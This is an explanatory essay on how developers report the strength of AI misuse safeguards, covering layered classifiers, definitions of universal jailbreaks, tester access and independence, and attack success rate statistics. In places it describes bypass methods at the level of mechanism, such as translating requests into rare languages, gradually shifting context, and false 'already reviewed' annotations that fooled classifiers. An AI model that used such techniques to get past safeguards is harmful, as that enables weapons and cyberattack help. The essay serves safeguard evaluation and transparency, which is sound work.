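# How to report the strength of imperfect AI misuse safeguards honestly

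## What misuse safeguards do and what a pass mark leaves out

Misuse safeguards are measures to stop people from getting seriously harmful help from an AI model, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. The model's developer designs and runs them, and usually also tells the public how well they work. For some years these public accounts mattered little, because developers could argue that their models did not know enough to be dangerous. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), dates the end of that argument to the spring of 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. The claim that such a model was safe to release then depended on its safeguards.

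Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates how much can depend on these safeguards. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. In this one, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company released the model to the public with safeguards meant to block such help. The card's summary has only one sentence on how well the cybersecurity safeguards hold up under attack, which states that Anthropic had not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The summary leaves out how many less severe jailbreaks were found and how hard anyone looked. A later chapter covers robustness testing, but the card is more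 than 200 pages long and many people will read only the summary.

### One request through the layers

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of safeguards that a hypothetical developer would put between such a model and a person who wants help with one step in making a weapon. Real systems look much like the hypothetical one. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has a similar list.

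The person first needs an account. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe checks identity at this point, so that someone it has banned cannot easily return. The check fails when a person borrows, buys or fakes an identity.

The request then goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI model that scores messages for danger. The system blocks and logs any message that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful questions but also blocks more harmless ones (each of these is a false refusal). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to be surer of catching the harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, notes that some classifiers also fail when no single message looks harmful by itself.

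If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse. Refusal training changes what the model tends to do but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who finds a wording that the training did not cover can still get at it. The Forum adds that where a developer lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals.

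If the model answers, an output classifier checks the reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Its failures also depend on what text it checks. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that separate classifiers for questions and answers missed exchanges whose harm was clear only when the question and answer were read together. They built a classifier that checks both together, and their first version took about 50 percent more compute to run.

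Offline monitoring may still catch misuse that gets past these safeguards. Software, and sometimes people, search stored conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this reason, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the policy carries "real costs" with customers. Monitoring often comes too late, since the attacker may already have the answer. Human reviewers are slow, and they intrude on users' privacy by reading private conversations. When they find misuse, the developer can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or in grave cases go to the police. A ban is only as effective as the identity checks that stop the user from opening a new account.

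Developers also repair the layers over time. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they report and retrains its models on the new ones every 24 hours. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such work "maintenance safeguards". Because this work can change a safeguard's strength, any statement about that strength needs a date.

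None of these layers helps once someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs the model elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats theft as a separate route of access that safeguard testers have to consider.

### Why nobody promises a perfect safeguard

Developers find weaknesses in these layers by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent or for research. Red-teamers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so that an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

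Definitions of a "universal" technique differ in what it must achieve. Cunningham and colleagues count a technique as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain. Clymer and colleagues ask for much more, an automatic recipe that gets the same answers as unrestricted access would. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it as a technique that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. The stricter the definition, the easier it is to say truthfully that nobody found a universal technique, so a report has to state its threshold each time it uses the term.

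Anthropic wrote of Fable 5 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks. CNAS explains that this is because a model learns the line between what to answer and what to refuse from examples. More and better examples make the line more accurate, but part of it is always in the wrong place, and attackers look for those errors. People who protect banks and computer networks have long worked with imperfect defenses. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says defenders try to deter attacks by making them harder, more expensive and riskier.

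If every safeguard can fail, "passed" can only mean that some attacker, with some amount of effort, did not get some result. The word doesn't specify the attacker, the effort or the result, and it omits the partial failures found during testing. "Adequate" and stronger praise have the same fault. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". They may well be, but the announcement doesn't give the hours spent, the success rate or the type of attacker, so a reader cannot tell the verdict apart from politeness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes "our strongest safeguards yet" and also reports that tests had found regressions in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted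 what the models refuse. Both statements can be true, but the report of regressions is more useful.

### Two models that both pass

An outside firm tests two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch. Ten testers get ten hours each to find a universal jailbreak, which the firm defines as one technique that gets detailed answers to at least eight of ten harmful requests. Nobody finds one in either model. Both developers truthfully write "passed independent red-teaming".

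Now let the firm carry on until something breaks. All the figures are invented.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower jailbreaks found within the original ten hours each | 6 | 1 |
| Working time to the first universal jailbreak | 14 hours | 310 hours |
| Who found it | One tester with no specialist training | Three specialists with their own software |
| Accounts lost to bans on the way | 1 | 45 |
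| Harmful requests it works on | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

An amateur can get past Alder's safeguards in a weekend. Getting past Birch's takes three specialists about two and a half working weeks each, plus a steady supply of new accounts. The pass mark was ten hours, so it can't reflect anything that happens after that. The top row of the table is more awkward for the two developers, because the firm already had those numbers on the day both models passed.

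Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older classifier system, after 27 hours on average, and one in the newer system, after 100 hours. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The ratio between the two times is rough because the testers reported their own hours and the newer system's figure comes from a single jailbreak. Still, both systems would fail a test that only checks whether a universal jailbreak exists, and the result would not show the difference between them.

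A cheaper system in the same paper appeared to do better, because testers in Anthropic's paid programme found no jailbreak that answered all the target questions in full detail. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether the system passed therefore depended on who attacked it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reader who skips the footnote would think nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

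### What makes a report honest

An honest safeguard report leaves a competent reader as confident in the safeguards as the evidence justifies, taking failures and gaps into account. A competent reader knows the basic vocabulary and reads the whole report, but has no inside knowledge of the company.

A report can contain only true sentences and still fail this standard. "Passed independent red-teaming" is true of Alder, but anyone who relies on it will trust Alder far too much. A true sentence can also make readers trust a safeguard too little, as would happen if Birch's developer wrote only "experts found a universal jailbreak". Omissions matter too, because a reader tends to assume that someone checked whatever the report leaves out. If nobody tested the bans, the report has to say so.

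Readers also need different information depending on the decision they face. A business deciding whether to rely on the model will care as much about false refusals as about jailbreaks. A model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. A government has to decide how to respond to a newly reported jailbreak, and CNAS lists options ranging from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. Other developers want to know whether their own systems share the weakness. People building products on the model need to know how far the tests apply to their setting, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) urged the US AI Safety Institute to give developers guidance on communicating uncertainty about this.

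Researchers have to decide where to look next and whether what they have found is new. Their work also helps developers, because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Some researchers review developers' reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how much an outsider could verify.

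### The case for pass or fail, and the reply

There is still a good case for a plain verdict, because a developer either releases a model or holds it back, and someone eventually has to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' safety frameworks as ultimately about that question.

Outsiders can also enforce a threshold that a company has set in advance. A 2023 UK government paper on emerging safety practice described companies setting risk thresholds beforehand, tying specific protections to each, and being prepared to pause if the protections were missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, observes that new legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account. A regulator can check whether a company crossed a threshold much more easily than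 whether it weighed a page of numbers sensibly. A company that badly wants to release a model will usually find a way to interpret those numbers that justifies the release.

Lay readers may also misread test results. If they learn that 2 percent of attacks succeed, they may conclude that the model is safe, forgetting that an attacker can keep trying. They may consider it a scandal that experts broke a model's safeguards in 100 hours, when that could be among the better results on record. CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

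These reasons justify having a threshold and stating the verdict plainly at the top of the report, but not publishing the verdict alone. A threshold is a decision applied to a measurement, so the developer still needs the measurement. In the process Clymer and colleagues describe, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each has obtained over time. The developer adds the delay that bans would cause a real attacker, which a separate group of testers estimates. It compares the total with how long would-be attackers are likely to persist, and from that estimates how much the model adds to existing risk. It compares the estimate with a threshold only after these steps, and does not deploy the model if the estimate is above it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also says that thresholds based on measured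 effectiveness allow transparent decisions about release.

Reporting the recorded hours alongside the verdict has practical uses. Clymer and colleagues assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. A government worried about a well-funded team can't use the resulting verdict, but it can take the hours and ask how much faster such a team would be. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can rerun the method's last steps instead of arguing about whether the old "pass" still stands. Those steps rely on surveys of expert opinion, so the final risk estimate deserves less trust than the hours it is based on, which seems a good reason to publish the hours. A shared scale would also help. When a disputed jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, industry and government had no agreed way to describe how serious it was.

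Four measures can support the verdict. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack obtains harmful help, and a report has to specify which. Time-to-break is the working time that a stated kind of attacker needs to find a stated kind of jailbreak. Attack cost is the money and computing that a successful attack requires. The last measure is a list of known bypass classes, which are families of jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism. Each class is described without a usable prompt and rated for severity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for such ratings. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

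## Stating what was tested, under what access and by whom

These four measures mean little without a description of the tests that produced them. A jailbreak found in six hours is alarming if the attacker was an amateur with an ordinary account, but less so if the attacker was a professional who could see the classifier's scores during the attack. A safeguard report therefore has to start by describing what the safeguards were meant to stop, who attacked them, what the attackers could see, and who had a say over the published text.

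### AISI's five principles

In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes doing this work in five steps, each of which should leave the developer with something in writing. The paper comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule for users into a duty for the safeguards, so a policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. It adds which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming about them.
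2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists and describes everything it intends to deploy. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest working. Some readers may get fewer details than others, where the details are commercially sensitive.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on fixed sets of prompts, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.
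4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write out the justification. AISI suggests showing it to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

A developer that attacks its safeguards before writing the requirements can write them to fit whatever the safeguards happened to stop.

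Anthropic's summary of its ASL-3 protections (ASL-3 is one level on the company's scale of safety standards) is a usable example of the first two steps. Anthropic names the most worrying attack as a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, which extracts detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. Testers can use this definition because it sets how good the answers must be and how many questions they must cover. The summary then lists classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. It also lists an exemption for some users, who get models whose output these classifiers don't restrict. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals. Exemptions like these belong in the report because results from an ordinary account don't apply to exempt ones.

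### Which requests count as harmful

Harmful and legitimate cybersecurity requests are hard to tell apart because attackers and a company's own security staff often ask for the same things. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a scheme that sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block everything |
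| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false refusal |

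Anthropic also lists what these classifiers don't cover. Fraud, cheating in games and theft from crypto wallets are out of scope, in some cases because other classifiers deal with them. Tricking the model into revealing its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is also out of scope, and Anthropic publishes that prompt anyway.

The third row contains most of the safety margin. This margin catches more harmful requests and also makes jailbreaks less harmful, because an attacker who only just gets past the classifier will usually get help that was unlikely to do much damage.

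The margin also changes what counts as a failure. In its redeployment post, Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it mostly unlocks requests inside the margin, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls after learning of this. Anthropic classed the finding as minor. In its own tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

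Anthropic has a good case here, but its own categories complicate it. Exploit development is in the high-risk row, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The demonstration code looks like a failure if judged by the type of task, but not if judged by what an attacker would gain over tools already available. Anthropic openly applies the second test when it sorts vulnerability finding into two rows, but its entry for exploits has no such exception. It also published the detailed list after the dispute, too late to settle it. If Anthropic had published the list at launch and said which test applies, the two sides might at least have argued about the same thing.

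A report also needs to state which parts of the system its claims cover. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the technique only got the model past its conversational refusals, and that separate classifiers enforce the strongest protections. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 similarly says that sustained expert attacks on biology safeguards could make the model itself fail, but that a classifier identified the important jailbreaks. This defense is reasonable, because an attacker gains nothing from a failed refusal if the next layer stops the answer. But the report then has to state that its claim is about all the layers together, and it should also give results for each layer. Otherwise a developer can count successful refusals as evidence of safety while dismissing failed ones as unimportant.

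Testers have to turn the categories into specific requests before they can run a test. Clymer and colleagues have experts in the relevant threat write a set of requests that represents the ways someone could cause the harm. Publishing the requests may be unwise, but a developer can safely publish how many there were in each category, who wrote them and how graders decided whether an answer was harmful.

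### Who the attacker is

"Novice", "skilled individual" and "funded group" are a workable start for describing an attacker, but each label needs some numbers. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and a budget of at most $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A reader who disagrees with any of these figures can at least see what to change.

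A description of an attacker should separate skill at jailbreaking from expertise in a relevant field such as virology, because a person can have either without the other. A virologist, for example, may know nothing about jailbreaks. Anthropic makes this distinction when it grades jailbreaks.

Testers are almost never the people the developer is worried about. Clymer and colleagues ask that testers be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with competitive resources and good incentives to succeed. If such testers need a long time to get past the safeguards, real novices will probably need longer. But a developer whose safeguards held up against hobbyists has learned little about how they would fare against a well-funded team. Novices can also buy jailbreaks they can't find themselves. The developer described in their paper monitors black markets and buys up jailbreaks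 whose price falls to what a novice might pay. A report that assumes a novice attacker should state whether that attacker might buy jailbreaks.

### Ordinary and grey-box access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts testers' access by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the model's full internal activity, and gray-box access lies in between. The paper has a separate category for access to things outside the model, such as source code and internal test results.

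For safeguards a broader meaning is more useful: grey-box access is anything that gives testers more information or fewer restrictions than an ordinary user has. That can be a great many things, so the label alone isn't enough and a report should itemise them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) does this well. For tests of its biology safeguards that began in May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI:

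- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of the model with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- test runs with some protections switched off, including account bans

This kind of access makes testers much faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers first working out an attack on an unprotected model, then refining it against increasingly strong defenses. Anthropic also let them see the classifiers' scores. A tester with the score can tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through, while an ordinary user learns only that the system blocked the message. AISI has confirmed that its work for both companies depended on non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

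A developer can fairly object that results obtained this way make its safeguards look weaker than they are. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of these advantages, and that AISI found some failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. Late in the project, a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

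A fault that is hard to find may still be easy to exploit. Government testers found they could bypass Anthropic's early classifiers entirely with certain annotations, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic has since fixed this. Inside access may well have helped the testers find the fault, but an outsider could have had the same idea, and a popular model has many users with months to try things. Faults that look harmless can also become useful to attackers in combination. CAISI, the US testing centre, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The flaws endangered the agent's users, so this was a test of product security, not of misuse safeguards. OpenAI fixed them within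 one business day.

The report should therefore include both the grey-box result, as an early warning of what patient attackers may achieve later, and an estimate for ordinary users. The simplest way to get that estimate is to have a second group of testers start from ordinary accounts. To account for bans alone, the developer can instead let testers keep their accounts and add the estimated delay from bans to their hours, as in the method of Clymer and colleagues.

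### Single answers, agent tasks and versions

Some evaluators test a model by asking it a question and grading the reply. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it can miss harm that builds up over a conversation or a long piece of work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic criticised reliance on single prompts and refusal rates in a November 2026 paper. A model may respond properly at first and then comply with a harmful request after the user has gradually changed the context.

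The gap is widest for agents, models that carry out many steps on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added protections against large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and against chaining several exploits together. Testing with single questions can't show whether those protections work. A report should therefore state how long the tasks were, which tools the model had, and whether the safeguards checked each step or only the final answer.

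The exact version tested matters as much as the type of task. Before Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic gave it a new cyber classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic separately updated the biology classifier, which now triggers on many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. "Fable 5's safeguards" therefore refers to several different systems. If testers attacked a prototype, the developer also has to argue that the released version is at least as strong, a step that Clymer and colleagues make explicit in their argument.

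A report can even name the wrong model. In the GPT-5.5 card, the written verdict on whether the model could speed up AI research twice names GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. This text is probably left over from an earlier card, but read literally, the verdict doesn't cover GPT-5.5. The card also reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which draws on AISI's account, reports two in ten for what appears to be the same simulation. A different version of the model or a later batch of runs could explain the difference, but neither the card nor the article mentions one.

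AISI set a better example in December 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions AISI disclosed. The models' safeguards were off, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than the strength of their safeguards. Someone who heard only that "the UK government tested GPT-6.2 Astra" could easily take it for a safeguard test. No human defenders were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also disclosed that it had configured a router badly by mistake, which gave the models a better starting position than intended.

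### Six hours with GPT-5.5

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring of 2026, and the published account is unusually candid but short on details. Before release, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests and a version of the model with its safeguards in place. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got forbidden help on every request in the set, including in multi-turn agent tasks. Success on every request is the strictest threshold a universal jailbreak can meet on a fixed set of questions. The six-hour figure applies only to cyber, because break times differ between domains.

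OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a "configuration issue" in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI released the model and writes in the card that it remains committed to working with AISI on safeguards.

According to the card's next paragraph, outside red-teamers also attacked the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns, and the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from "these campaigns". OpenAI doesn't state whether AISI's jailbreak was among them, so this result doesn't confirm that OpenAI fixed the problem AISI found, though it may have. Blocking known jailbreaks is also much easier than resisting new ones. AISI's experts needed less than a working day to find theirs, and the card includes no figure for how long they would need against the updated system.

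OpenAI also doesn't give the number of requests or experts, so the six hours could be one person's work or a team's combined time. It doesn't say whether account bans were on or what was wrong with the configuration. The last omission has already caused some confusion. The Decoder places the fault in the "deployed version", which would mean that the public had it too, while OpenAI places it in the version provided to AISI. The Decoder's wording is probably imprecise, but one more sentence in the card would have prevented the doubt.

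The disclosure still has value because OpenAI published an embarrassing result about a model it was about to sell and acknowledged that the outside check was incomplete.

### Who paid, who set the questions and who approved the text

Business Standard notes that most testing still happens inside the companies, so an outside test deserves extra weight. How much depends on how independent the tester was, and the word "independent" alone gives readers little information, as does "passed".

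A firm that depends on contracts from developers has a reason to judge them leniently, even if nobody asks it to. Publicly funded testers don't have that reason, but they may lose access if they upset a developer, since outsiders' access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the structural independence of outside assessors as an unsolved problem, partly because the work is expensive and often requires privileged access. AISI's result on GPT-5.5 is some evidence that a publicly funded body can still report unfavorable findings. A report should name the testers and state who paid them and whether the developer could have ended their access. Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, so readers can't judge their skill or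 interests.

The choice of test requests can also bias a result. OpenAI supplied the requests in AISI's test, which makes sense because the company knows what its policy forbids, but it could have chosen ones its safeguards would easily block. The jailbreak worked on every request, so the selection didn't make the safeguards look stronger. If AISI had found no jailbreak, it would have mattered a great deal that OpenAI supplied the requests. To test GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, OpenAI combined its own prompts with ones that experts developed to fit its risk categories. That seems the better design, provided the report gives separate results for the two sets.

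The third thing to state is who approved the text. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, disclosed this at the start of its 2026 capability evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is separate from OpenAI's own system card for the model. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In a footnote, METR explains that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions or its tone as a result. METR could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

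Other testers could copy this note almost word for word. METR defends the arrangement because developers can share more technical detail if they know it will go no further, and the note still gives readers what they need to discount the result. But readers can't learn from it how often this kind of review stops a report from being published, because outsiders never see those reports. Developers could help by listing every outside test they commissioned, including those whose results they don't publish.

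The law is starting to require outside scrutiny of AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Auditing compliance is different from testing safeguards by attacking them, and the same paper notes that most outside evaluators have so far had no access to developers' live internal systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and that secure facilities could provide this access while protecting company secrets. It also finds that the facilities now in place fall short of what is possible.

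### A vague claim made precise

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI writes that its internal safety group found that the cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Like "passed", the phrase leaves open too much: which risks, from whom, and how small is sufficient. Most of the material for a better version is a few pages further on in the same card. Parentheses mark the details that OpenAI would have to fill in:

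> Before release, AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 (model version, safeguard version and dates). Its experts (how many, with what access, and whether bans were on) took six hours to develop one technique that got forbidden help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied (how many, and of what kinds), including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. AISI could not verify the final configuration because of a fault in the version it received (what the fault was, and whether AISI has tested again). The final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside campaigns (who ran them, who paid, and whether AISI's jailbreak was also blocked). The time an expert would need to find a new jailbreak is (a figure, or "not measured"). OpenAI's safety group judged the remaining risk acceptable for release (against which attackers, and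 by what threshold).

This version is longer and much less reassuring than the original. OpenAI presumably knows nearly everything that belongs in the parentheses, and very little of it would help an attacker.

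## Reporting the share of attacks that succeed

After the description of the test, most readers look for the attack success rate (ASR). Testers choose what counts as a success and what counts as a chance to succeed, and those choices can move the ASR from near 0% to near 100%, so it is harder to interpret than it seems.

Suppose testers attack Birch, the stronger of the two hypothetical models introduced earlier, with 200 harmful requests, trying each one 20 times. Of the 4,000 attempts, 60 succeed, spread across 24 requests. The developer can truthfully report an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5 percent per attempt or 12 percent per request. The rate per attempt measures how often a single message gets through. For serious misuse, the better guide is usually the rate per request, which measures the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in 20 tries.

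Some published studies report the success rate per request, and others report it per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because most jailbreak studies count requests, not attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counts attempts. In one test, he put each of 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in six fixed disguises, and 80 of the 46,956 attempts (0.17 percent) succeeded. If each success involved a different request, the rate per request would be about 1 percent, six times as high.

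Prompts that get no reply also complicate the denominator. In a different test, Franco had an AI model keep rewriting its prompts in response to refusals. This attack succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent of requests to Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 replied to only 56 percent of the attempts, against 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5, so most of the apparent difference came from unanswered prompts. Fable 5's lower overall rate reflects working safeguards if a classifier blocked those prompts, but not if the connection failed. A report should list unanswered prompts separately and explain why they got no reply.

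### What counts as a success

The definition of success can matter even more than the denominator. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers in several ways. One method counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases. In another, a language model judged whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

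One of the attacks translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was the highest of the eight attacks according to the phrase search, at 96.0 percent, and the lowest according to the language model, at 2.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but gives no help with the request itself.

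When many of the test requests are harmless, a high ASR mostly shows that the models answer ordinary questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found questions about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Models in that earlier comparison had answered between 31 and 52 percent of the 160 requests without any jailbreak.

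### How many tries the attacker gets

Attackers can try again, and a small chance of success adds up. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts (k), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.99)^100, or about 63 percent. A report could therefore describe the same safeguard with either figure, depending on whether it measures success per attempt or over 100 attempts.

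Researchers have made misleading comparisons by overlooking how many attempts each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89 percent for its new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the older one on a single answer. They liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each with its randomness setting turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. Another study had reported 88 percent on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although it used a different grader.

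Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each request 100 times without a jailbreak, at a normal randomness setting. They got at least one harmful answer for 50 percent of the requests according to their stricter grader, or about 42 percent by an informal reading. A report that gives results for 100 tries with a jailbreak should therefore also give results for 100 tries without it, so that readers can tell how much the jailbreak raised the success rate.

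But real tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. By the formula, Birch's rate of 1.5 percent per try would produce at least one success on 26 percent of requests after 20 tries. The testers got 12 percent, because many of the successes were repeats on the same easy requests. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. The success rate is then 1 percent per try, and the share of requests with at least one success is still 1 percent after 100 tries. In experiments on a small open model, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) estimated that the choice of request accounted for 69 percent of the variation in whether a try succeeded.

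Attackers also learn from their failures, so later tries can be better than earlier ones. In Franco's study this effect ran out quickly, since most successes came within one or two rounds of revision. Account bans may end the series of tries. Because some of these effects raise the chance of eventual success and others lower it, the formula is better as a warning than as an estimate. A report should give the measured ASR after, say, 1, 10 and 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend such a curve. They saw one attack beat another by 64 percent to 32 on one model, then lose by 16 percent to 66 after they changed how many tries each attack had and how the tries were arranged.

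### What zero successes can rule out

Developers often report that no attack succeeded. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent trials, n. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest true rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large. The true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent after 1,000 trials without a success, 3 percent after 100, and 26 percent after ten.

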